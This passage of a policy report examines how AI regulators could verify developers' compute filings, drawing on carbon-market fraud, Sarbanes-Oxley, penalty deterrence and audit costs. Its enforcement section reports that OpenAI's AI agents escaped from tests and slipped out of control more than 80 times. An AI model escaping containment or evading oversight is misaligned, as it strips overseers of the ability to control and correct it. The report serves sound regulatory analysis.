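- **Liaoning Dongmei**, a laboratory, put false dates on its test reports.

SinoCarbon blamed Covid quarantine rules for its shortcomings and said that companies had deceived it with false documents. The other three did not respond to S&P Global's questions.

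Plants benefited from faking samples because of a rule intended to encourage honest measurement. A plant that had not tested its coal had to use a default carbon content, which the ministry had deliberately set roughly a quarter above that of typical power-station coal. A favourable test could therefore cut a plant's reported emissions by about a fifth. Plants that had thrown away their samples could get that reduction only by faking new ones.

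AI regulators could create the same temptation by assuming that chips without a reliable meter ran at peak speed. That would multiply the hypothetical Kestrel model's reported compute by two and a half and give its developer a strong reason to forge better records. A high default is safe only if the regulator can check the evidence that companies offer in its place.

China has since made it harder to invent evidence long after the event by having power companies upload supporting documents within 40 days of the end of each month. The Chongqing Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于2024年度纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报* reports that during 2024 technical reviewers found 286 problems at 32 companies and sent filings back 203 times, or about once for every two monthly filings. Usually the documents were incomplete or did not support the reported figures. Many of these problems were probably ordinary mistakes,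 but the reviewers found them while the companies could still look for the missing records. In 2023 China's highest court and prosecutors also confirmed that criminal law applies to agencies that falsify carbon data, according to CGTN (2023).

### What an AI regulator could copy

The European monitoring plan would be the easiest part to copy. Before a large training run, the developer would submit its counting rules, the logs it would keep and its method for filling gaps in them. If the plan required counting all tokens, Kestrel's developer could no longer leave out a final stage of training by calling it "refinement". AI training changes faster than power stations do, so the regulator would have to approve amendments within days. The EU limits the burden of approving amendments by letting operators put minor details in written procedures outside the approved plan.

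The EU demands more accuracy from large plants because a 1% error at a large plant involves more tonnes. Accuracy tiers for compute would need a different basis, because distance from the threshold matters more than size. If Kestrel's reported 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP has an uncertainty of 2.5%, the true figure could be as high as 9.84 × 10^25, which is still below the American threshold. With an uncertainty of 5%, it could be as high as 10.08 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The regulator could therefore require each developer to measure accurately enough to show which side of the threshold it is on. A developer far below the threshold could use a rough estimate.

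Accredited verifiers would also help, but the Chinese cases show that the regulator has to inspect their work, especially if the companies they check pay them. A verifier's file should record who examined which logs and when. With such records, the regulator could have caught SinoCarbon's absent signatories by making a few phone calls.

An independent total for AI computing would be the most valuable check and the hardest to produce. It could be estimated from the number of advanced chips sold or the electricity that large data centres use. It would not show which company had filed a false report. But if the chip-hours declared by all developers accounted for only half the chips sold, the regulator would know that it was missing companies, sites or whole kinds of work.

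### Where fuel and computing differ

The carbon in fuel limits how much CO2 a plant can produce. Each tonne of carbon that burns completely becomes 3.664 tonnes of CO2, and a standard emission factor for natural gas is usually accurate to within about 4%. A plant's gas bill therefore gives a close estimate of its emissions. A bill for chip-hours is a much less reliable guide to computation, because chip utilisation varies and the same bill could represent three times as many operations at one company as at another.

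A plant can also measure its CO2 directly, with instruments in the chimney that record the gas's concentration and flow every hour. AI chips do not yet have an equivalent meter.

The EPA's electronic checks would also be weaker for AI. A power station burns similar fuel every year, and the EPA can compare it with many similar plants. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each new model may use different methods and chips, so an unusual figure may be correct.

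The biggest difference from AI reporting is that a tonne of CO2 from coal counts the same whether the plant was making electricity or cement, whereas an operation counts under AI laws only if it was part of training. Aircraft can find a methane leak that a company never reported, but satellite images and power readings cannot show which model a computation is for or whether an exemption applies.

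Under the EU Emissions Trading System, an operator may count the CO2 from biomass, such as wood pellets, as zero if the fuel meets the EU's sustainability rules, even though the chimney emits just as much gas. Laboratories can use radiocarbon to tell new plant material from fossil fuel, but they cannot tell whether the wood came from a sustainable source, so the operator has to show certificates that follow the fuel through its supply chain. A developer could likewise record the purpose of each computing job. However, a regulator can question the growers and traders behind a biomass certificate, which are separate companies from the operator, while the only people who know what a training job was for usually work for the developer.

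## Inquiries, corrections and penalties when figures do not match

When a developer's figures don't match another record, the regulator has to find out why before it decides whether to close the file, require a correction or seek a fine. In the hypothetical Kestrel case, the developer reported 67 million H100-hours of training, but its cloud provider billed it for 134 million hours. The developer may have lied, made a mistake or used the other 67 million hours to serve customers.

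### Why a failed check is not proof

Suppose developers submit 200 compute filings over several years, and 10 of them are materially too low. The regulator compares each filing with an outside estimate. Because such estimates can be off by a factor of two, the test flags 90% of the false filings but also 10% of the accurate ones. That makes 9 false filings and 19 accurate ones. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that a flagged filing is false is:

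**9 ÷ (9 + 19) = 32%**

The chance depends heavily on how common false filings are. If only 2 of the 200 were false, it would be about 8%. Nobody knows the real rate for AI developers.

A second test with the same accuracy, based on separate records such as the cloud provider's invoices, would flag about 8 of the 9 false filings and 2 of the 19 accurate ones. About 81% of the filings flagged by both tests would then be false. But if both tests rely on the same mistaken assumption about chip utilisation, the second adds little evidence.

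A false filing may also be an honest mistake. If half the false filings are, only about 40% of the filings that fail both tests are lies, and a regulator that accused all those developers of lying would usually be wrong. Civil cases generally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal cases require far more. The regulator should therefore use the tests to decide whom to question.

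### From a question to a corrected filing

The regulator's first letter should order the developer to preserve its records, because its staff can infer from a question about Kestrel's chip-hours which logs matter. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers redacted documents but not training logs. However, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

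The same letter should ask for an explanation without revealing what the regulator knows. For example, it could ask how many H100-hours the developer rented during the period and what it used them for. If the developer answers 67 million, it has contradicted the invoices. If it answers 134 million and says that half went to serving customers, the regulator can check the split against the token logs.

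If the answer is unconvincing, the regulator has to compel the developer to produce documents. In California, SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the records behind an incident report, but the Attorney General can issue an investigative subpoena. In the EU, the Commission can demand the documents itself, and Article 92 of the AI Act also lets it evaluate the model.

If the filing is wrong, the developer should correct it even if nobody is at fault. The correction should give the old and new figures, the cause of the error, the date staff discovered it and any other filings it affects. American securities rules offer a model. A listed company that concludes that investors can no longer rely on its published accounts must announce this within four business days, often before it has worked out the right numbers.

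For Kestrel, a corrected total of 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP would also mean that the developer had been subject to the state laws all along. The developer would have to correct the number and publish the documents it had skipped.

### What the law penalises

| Rule | Conduct covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers that make false statements about catastrophic risk or their framework, fail to file, fail to report an incident or break their own framework | $1 million per violation |
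| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Similar conduct, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Breaches of the reporting, audit and verification duties | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, including incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
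| US false-statements law | Knowingly and wilfully lying to the federal government about a material fact | Usually five years in prison, plus a fine |

The exception for honest mistakes in California's SB 53 covers only false statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. An engineer who sincerely believed a wrong total but never checked it might meet only the good-faith requirement. If Kestrel's developer honestly undercounted and therefore filed nothing, the exception would not excuse the missing documents, although the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

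The law prohibits every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause names only large frontier developers. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

Illinois has a similar ban with its own good-faith exception, and copied its fines from New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois too leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives private citizens no right to sue.

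The federal bill would punish continuing violations much more harshly. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Justice Department and participating state attorneys general could seek the daily fines. A developer that defied an emergency order restricting a dangerous model could face fines of $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. That clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws.

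The EU AI Act allows fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so the Commission would not have to prove that a developer lied. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first formal cases under these rules are in preparation.

It is a crime under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code to make a false statement, even when not under oath, or to deliberately conceal a material fact. The law applies only to matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, so it would not normally cover a false report sent only to California's state government. Prosecutors must also prove that the person knew the statement was false, which is difficult when a figure passed through several departments.

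### Making an executive sign

Congress tried to solve this problem for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management. Under section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the act was wilful.

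The evidence on whether this improved reporting is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies' manipulation of accounting estimates rose until 2002 and then fell. But after that, companies more often changed their actual business to reach profit targets, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. AI developers might respond similarly, by moving computation into exempt categories instead of falsifying the total.

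Investors did not clearly value the signatures either. In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant market reaction. Hirtle (2006) studied only bank holding companies and found that share prices rose at those that certified early. None of this research isolates the long-term effect of certification, because Congress changed the rules for auditors and internal controls at the same time.

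Prosecutors have also found certification cases hard to win. Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the new certification rules. Several former HealthSouth finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005.

Certification may still be useful because it creates records. Before signing, executives often ask the managers below them to sign for their own parts of the report. SB 53 does not require any executive to sign anything. If it did, Kestrel's chief executive might ask the head of infrastructure to confirm the list of training jobs and the head of research to confirm that no stage was missing. An investigator would then know whom to question about the missing 67 million hours. The certificate should cover the completeness of the list and the counting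 rules as well as the arithmetic.

### Whether the fine outweighs the gain

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by understating its compute, perhaps by releasing a model months earlier, and has a 10% chance of being caught. If it cared only about money, it would compare the gain with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

| Maximum fine | Expected fine | Share of the $50 million gain |
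|---|---|---|
| $1 million, one violation in California | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| $3 million, one repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $300,000 | 0.6% |
| $365 million, one violation lasting a year under the FRONTIER Act | $36.5 million | 73% |
| $1.5 billion, 3% of $50 billion in turnover | $150 million | 300% |

At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to reach $500 million to cancel out the $50 million gain. With California's $1 million fine, the developer would come out $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. With the EU's maximum fine, cheating would lose money on average once the chance of detection passed 3.3%.

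California's legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, among other concessions to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The higher limit would have made little difference in this example, since it would have raised the expected fine only to $1 million.

The European fine deters large companies much better than small ones. A fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1.5 billion for OpenAI, whose current annualized revenue is about $50 billion, and €15 million for a developer with turnover of €500 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected fines are about $150 million and €1.5 million. The smaller developer might gain just as much as OpenAI from releasing a model early.

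Regulators rarely impose these maximum fines, but one false total can lead to several violations. If Kestrel's developer had revenue above $500 million, it might have failed to publish a framework, publish a transparency report and send four quarterly summaries. Together, these failures could cost it $6 million in fines.

Courts can also count violations in ways that turn a small fine into a large one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the courts counted each of about 240,000 misleading communications as a separate violation. SB 53 does not define a violation, so it is unclear whether a false statement left on a website for a year counts once or many times.

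Better verification lowers the fine needed for deterrence. If outside records raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, a $100 million fine would cancel out a $50 million gain. Legislators could also tie the fine to the gain, as federal criminal law already does by generally allowing a court to fine an offender up to twice the gain from the crime.

### Enforcement so far

The main public cases against AI developers concern missing risk assessments and AI agents that escaped from tests, not false compute figures or user counts.

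In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged from public documents alone that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times. The framework that OpenAI published in May, as the law requires, says the company will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The group checked what OpenAI published about its next three releases and found no tiers for any of them, Forlini reports. Penalties could reach $3 million if each release counted as one violation.

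OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said that the newer document explained how its practices matched the regulations. That may be a reasonable answer for cyber offence, where OpenAI had given one of the models, GPT-6 Astra, its highest rating. It is a weaker answer for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not assess.

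California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said that day that his office was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly likely to escalate its own inquiry into several developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

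California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI had admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

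The difference between 80 and 27 gives the state a reason to demand the full list of incidents and the rule OpenAI used to choose which ones to publish. It does not prove that OpenAI broke a reporting law, because the state had said in September that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, and the other incidents may have been minor.

The complaint also states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in OpenAI's published chronology, an internal alert came first and OpenAI then told Hugging Face. Only original records, such as time-stamped alerts and messages from 19 and 20 July, can show which account is right.

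The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to stop the conduct. At that rate, one violation for each of 80 incidents would cost the two entities $400,000 in total, so the order could matter more to OpenAI than the fines. A company spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company would keep sharing information with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

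The European Commission is at an earlier stage. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, partly to learn whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only these requests and was assessing the replies.

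The Commission may have trouble showing that the AI Act applies, because the Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already disputed this in October.

### Leniency for developers that correct themselves

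Large fines can make a regulator's work harder. A developer that might owe $1.5 billion has good reason to let its lawyers control every answer and to fight each request in court. Developers may also volunteer less information if they expect the state to use it against them, as California is now using OpenAI's count of 80 incidents.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is one way to encourage corrections without letting companies profit from violations. The agency waives the punitive part of a civil fine if a company finds a violation through its own regular checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it. The company has to come forward before the agency or someone else would have found the problem, and repeat violations do not qualify. The agency can still collect the money the company saved by breaking the rule.

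The same deal would work for compute filings only if the expected fine for keeping quiet exceeded the gain a developer would give up by confessing. Suppose Kestrel's developer discovers that its filing was false and has already gained it $50 million. Under an environmental-style policy, a developer that confessed would give up the $50 million and pay no fine. Keeping quiet would carry an expected fine of $150 million under the EU's maximum, so confessing would be cheaper. Under California's $1 million limit, the expected fine would be $100,000, and no discount on it could persuade the developer to give up $50 million.

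A leniency rule also needs a deadline. Otherwise a developer could file a low figure, release its model without the required documents and correct the total a few months later. An AI law could waive fines for corrections made within, say, 30 days of discovery and before the regulator has asked about the figure. A developer that waited until the regulator asked could still get a smaller reduction in its fine by quickly handing over complete records, but it should get no reduction if it had altered or deleted any.

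## Whether verification costs favour the largest developers

Audits, outside records and stored logs all cost money, and the companies that would pay for them differ widely in size. When Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, a large frontier developer with $600 million in revenue will have the same duties as OpenAI, whose revenue is about $50 billion. Critics say rules like this protect the biggest developers from competition, while supporters say the rules affect only companies that can easily afford them.

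### The case that verification protects incumbents

Much of the cost of an audit is fixed. A developer needs lawyers to interpret the law, engineers to keep the required logs and staff to answer the auditor's questions, however many customers it has. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testimony for the trade association NetChoice, Bos (2026) argued that large incumbents can absorb these costs more easily than startups.

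Bos also objected that the law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although none exist for the safety of frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic are well placed to supply such standards, because outside evaluators already work inside both companies. If those evaluators' practices become the accepted standard, newcomers will have to organize their records the way their largest rivals do.

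Newcomers may also struggle to find an auditor. Illinois requires auditors to have experience in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that this will significantly reduce the number of eligible auditors in the short term. The few who qualify might give priority to the largest developers, which can offer years of work, and might be reluctant to criticize a client whose fees they depend on.

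### The case that it does not

The state laws exempt most small companies from audits and from nearly all other requirements. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A startup that builds an app on another company's model does no training on that scale, and even a startup that does is exempt from the Illinois audit until its revenue passes $500 million.

The audit is also fairly modest in scope. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the auditor checks whether a developer kept its own safety commitments and does not have to judge whether those commitments are good enough. The center expects the law to encourage more people to become AI auditors, and thinks the delay until 2028 gives them enough time to develop methods.

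Audits might even help newcomers. A bank choosing between OpenAI and an unknown developer has little reason to trust the unknown developer's safety claims. If 20 such customers each demanded their own $100,000 review, the developer would face $2 million in reviews. A single report they all trusted could replace most of that work.

### What an audit might cost a developer

The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate for its proposed quarterly reports works out to about 330 hours a year per company, or $67,000 at $200 an hour. But that estimate covers only filling in the reports and answering questions, not an independent audit.

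If a person-week costs $10,000, the 27.5 person-weeks that METR spent assessing Anthropic would have cost about $275,000. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach also used $400,000 worth of model access. A review that needed that much staff time and model access would cost about $675,000, not counting the developer's own staff.

A full compliance programme would cost more. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) cites a consultants' estimate that Fortune 1000 companies spent an average of $5.9 million each in the first year that American companies had to have their financial controls audited. That is roughly $10 million at today's prices. The table compares these amounts with the revenue of two developers and the cost of one training run.

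| Annual cost | Share of $600 million revenue | Share of $50 billion revenue | Share of a $140 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (a short outside review) | 0.17% | 0.002% | 0.7% |
| $10 million (a full programme) | 1.7% | 0.02% | 7% |
| $30 million (three separate programmes) | 5% | 0.06% | 21% |

The smaller company pays 83 times as much per dollar of revenue in every row. In reality, the larger company would have more models, staff and data centres to audit, but even if its audit cost five times as much, the smaller company's burden would still be 17 times as heavy. The critics are right that the burden is uneven, but a company that can afford a $140 million training run is unlikely to fail because of a cost equal to 1.7% of its revenue.

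The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would reach companies with much less revenue. A company just above its lower thresholds, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, might average $17 million a year in revenue. A $10 million programme would take 60% of that revenue but equal only 3% of the company's average annual spending on AI. For a company funded mainly by investors, spending is the better measure of what it can afford.

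The comparison with training costs also depends on the compute threshold. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the same prices. If legislators lowered the threshold tenfold, as Anthropic has recommended for large developers, a $10 million programme would no longer be small compared with the training run. Smaller companies would then depend on the revenue threshold for protection.

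### What happened to small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides the most detailed evidence on how audit costs affect companies of different sizes. Section 404(b) requires a listed company's outside auditor to test the controls behind its accounts. Regulators first delayed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and Congress later exempted them permanently. Researchers can therefore compare similar companies on either side of the $75 million threshold.

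The economist Peter Iliev studied the cost of complying with section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in 2004, the rule's first year. Coates and Srinivasan report that compliance raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for a company worth $135 million, which is 0.4% of the company's value in one year. Iliev concluded in *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) that compliance reduced the market value of small companies on balance.

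The burden was also heavier for smaller companies. Those worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth over $1 billion, according to US Government Accountability Office figures reported by Fox News.

Researchers disagree about how much these costs later fell. In the surveys that Coates and Srinivasan reviewed, total costs fell by 15% to 40% in the second year and by about another 25% after regulators simplified the audit in 2007. But Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found less improvement among companies near the $75 million threshold. From 2004 to 2015, companies that had to comply paid about 50% more in audit fees than exempt ones. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then returned to roughly its early level after regulators demanded more thorough work.

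GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that companies losing their exemption paid a median of $219,000 (13%) more in audit fees that year. Fees generally levelled off the year after. The sample of 96 companies was not representative, but the result suggests that most of the increase comes when a company loses its exemption.

Exempting small companies also has costs. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But they also estimated that operating performance was $719 million lower because some exempt companies neither reported nor fixed weak controls. McCallen and colleagues, however, found no evidence that the audits made accounts more reliable, so the benefits of the audits are less certain than the fees.

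Companies' behavior gives another estimate of the cost. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied three size thresholds in American securities rules, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million of publicly held shares. Unusually many companies stayed just below each threshold while it was in force, but not before the rule began or after it ended. They mostly did this by replacing shares with debt, which leaves a company with a less suitable mix of funding. Ewens and colleagues estimated the cost of compliance from how much of that disadvantage companies would accept to avoid the rules.

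Disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company an estimated 4.1% of its market value, counting both present and future years. Much of the cost was fixed, so smaller companies paid a larger share of their value. Startups backed by venture capital have become less likely to list their shares since 2000, but removing all these rules would have reversed only 7.4% of that decline.

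Verification will probably also burden smaller AI developers disproportionately, but the Section 404 percentages do not apply to AI, because a company with $75 million in publicly held shares is tiny compared with any developer that Illinois will audit. Financial auditors also had long experience with company accounts when Section 404 took effect, whereas AI auditors are still developing their methods. The first AI audits could therefore cost more than expected and become cheaper with practice.

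The Sarbanes-Oxley evidence only weakly supports the claim that audits help newcomers win trust. Coates and Srinivasan describe a 2013 GAO survey in which 52% of companies said audits of internal controls gave them more confidence in other companies' reports. Only 30% thought their own audit had raised investors' confidence in them, and 16% thought it had made raising money easier. But a private AI developer with no reputation might gain more from its first independent report than a listed company gains from a control audit, because investors can already read the listed company's audited accounts.

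### Website suppliers after the EU's privacy law

Regulation can also favour large companies by changing whom customers trust. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos. The study covered the period around May 2018, when the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR. The researchers visited each site repeatedly through a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which suppliers their browser contacted.

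A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of the year both changes had disappeared overall. In advertising, however, where regulators had been most critical, websites still used 6% fewer suppliers than before the law and the market was 6.3% more concentrated.

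Johnson and colleagues could not tell how much of the rebound came from weak enforcement, because regulators fined nobody in this market during 2018. Use of these suppliers had also been growing for years, so the short-term results are more reliable than those for the end of the year. The study measured how many websites used each supplier, not prices or revenue.

The GDPR made websites responsible for the visitor data they shared with suppliers, which gave them a reason to pick well-known suppliers. The state AI laws do not penalize a business for buying from an unaudited developer, so they should give buyers less reason to pick well-known developers. That reason could become stronger if large customers or government agencies started to require audit reports, because small developers exempt from audits would have none to show. A voluntary, cheaper audit would give these developers a report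 to show. Developers choosing auditors may likewise pick the two or three firms that regulators already know.

### Who lobbied for and against audits

The largest companies took different sides on Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill (Schweikert 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked lawmakers to oppose it (WIRED, *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*). The Consumer Technology Association warned that there were too few qualified auditors. After the bill passed, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the governor to veto it, also objecting to the audits (CCIA 2026). The governor signed the bill in July.

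A startup would need an audit only if it earned more than $500 million a year. But the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers.

Groups whose backers include Google and Amazon opposed the audits, which does not fit a simple account of incumbents using audits to keep rivals out. OpenAI and Anthropic might still have expected an advantage. OpenAI's stated reason was that it wanted a common national standard for the most capable models. Anthropic also influenced the text, along with state officials, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI. Their amendments delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and specified who may carry out an audit and how developers can protect their secrets. Newcomers benefit from the extra year at least as much as Anthropic does.

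Industry had more success in New York. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that negotiators quietly removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after heavy influence from industry.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act include the nonprofit Fathom, which promotes independent verification and says it takes no corporate donations. More than 200 state legislators opposed an earlier draft because it would have overridden state laws, not because of the cost of audits. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the revised bill and reports that some critics of the draft now view the new version more favourably.

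### Companies near a threshold and open-weight developers

A company with just under $500 million in revenue has a reason to stay below that threshold. If the compliance programme required above it costs $10 million and each extra dollar of sales brings in 50 cents of profit, the company makes more profit with $500 million in revenue than with any amount between $500 million and $520 million. But a developer on course for $600 million would lose $50 million in profit by holding back sales to avoid the $10 million cost, so the threshold should not stop a company that is growing quickly.

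A company can stay below a threshold more cheaply by changing its accounts than by turning away customers. The listed companies that Ewens and colleagues studied kept their reported size down without changing their operations. An AI developer could similarly record only its own share of sales through a cloud provider, or leave synthetic data out of its compute total. Precise definitions would therefore do more to prevent avoidance than moving the threshold.

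The startup coalition's director, Jeremy Kudon, told Illinois lawmakers that the law could cover smaller companies that adapt open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is possible because a model's compute total includes both its original training and later fine-tuning. A startup that spent $50,000 adapting an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might count as a frontier developer. With revenue below $500 million, it would not need an audit, but it might have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. American legislators could avoid most such cases by copying the EU's one-third rule for companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

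Revenue is also a poor guide to the reach of an open model. A small laboratory may escape the audit because it earns little from a model that millions of people run on other companies' computers. But if a large corporation owns the laboratory, the law counts the whole group's revenue, even if the model earns nothing. Some checks are cheaper for open models, though, because anyone can count the parameters and test the model without the developer's help.

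### A small market for auditors

The shortage of auditors may be easier to fix than it sounds. If a full compliance audit takes four times as much work as METR's assessment of Anthropic, or 110 weeks of one person's time, ten developers would need about 25 full-time auditors in total. Illinois would then need several independent teams by 2028, rather than a large new industry. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers consider firms that already audit cybersecurity, which could add AI specialists.

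Financial auditing shows that a concentrated market can still serve small clients. In 2006 the GAO found that smaller companies appeared able to get the auditors they needed, although a few firms dominated the market. But AI auditors will have only a handful of clients, compared with thousands for financial auditors. Under international ethics rules for accountants, getting more than 15% of fees from one listed client is a potential threat to an audit firm's independence. An AI auditor with no other business would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below that threshold.

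The FRONTIER Act would allow a licensed verifier to subcontract parts of its work to specialists, so a general audit firm could enter the market without hiring every kind of expert. The GAO would report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and the barriers to entry. But the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first one able to take a client, so a single firm could be the only choice at first. Congress could instead start the one-year period when three unrelated verifiers have licences.

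King and Fathom expect competition between verifiers to improve verification. King argues that developers will avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers that choose their own verifier may also avoid strict ones, as the Gujarat experiment suggests. The threat of losing a licence works only if the department investigates lenient reports. Competition would do more good if verifiers competed for appointments from the regulator.

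### Reducing the burden on smaller developers

The most common remedy is to tier requirements by developer size. Illinois has a single revenue threshold for audits, while the FRONTIER Act has two tiers, and a developer must pass both a revenue and a spending threshold to fall into either one. King points out that a research company with nothing to sell yet could therefore spend well over $10 billion without needing a licensed verifier. King would apply the higher tier to any frontier developer that passes either threshold.

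Thresholds also need adjusting as costs change. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. This would protect small companies when computing becomes cheaper, but it would also prevent officials from covering a developer that had learned to build an equally dangerous model with less compute. King therefore wants officials to be able to lower the compute threshold as well as raise it.

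In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a much larger exemption, which would require control audits only for companies with more than $2 billion in publicly held shares. The accounting firm Schneider Downs reports that this would reduce the share of companies audited from 35% to 19%. The firm argues that size is a poor guide to the risk of faulty controls. Size is an even worse guide to risk in AI, because lower revenue does not make a developer's model safer. A better approach for smaller developers would be to keep the cheapest checks, such as filing a list of training jobs, and require full audits less often. A $10 million audit every three years would cost the $600 million company about 0.6% of its revenue a year, compared with 1.7% for an annual audit.

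Phasing in duties would spread the initial cost. Illinois gives a newly covered developer 90 days to hire an auditor, which is short if few are available. The Securities and Exchange Commission's proposal would give newly listed companies 60 months, but an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. A year would be a reasonable compromise if the developer still had to file its compute figures and keep its logs from the first day.

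Shared public tools could lower the cost for everyone. A regulator could publish a standard form for training jobs, software that calculates compute from it and a model contract for auditors. The 2007 changes to Sarbanes-Oxley audits are encouraging because costs fell after regulators let auditors concentrate on the main risks and reuse others' work. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI centre. That would be $10 million for each of ten developers, as much as the full programme in the table.

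Fees scaled to revenue would remove most of the remaining difference. Suppose the $600 million and $50 billion companies had to fund $20 million of audits through a common levy. If they split it equally, each would pay $10 million. If they split it in proportion to revenue, the smaller company would pay about $240,000 and the larger one $19.8 million, each 0.04% of revenue. Illinois will charge large developers pro rata fees to run its programme, but each developer will still pay for its own audit.

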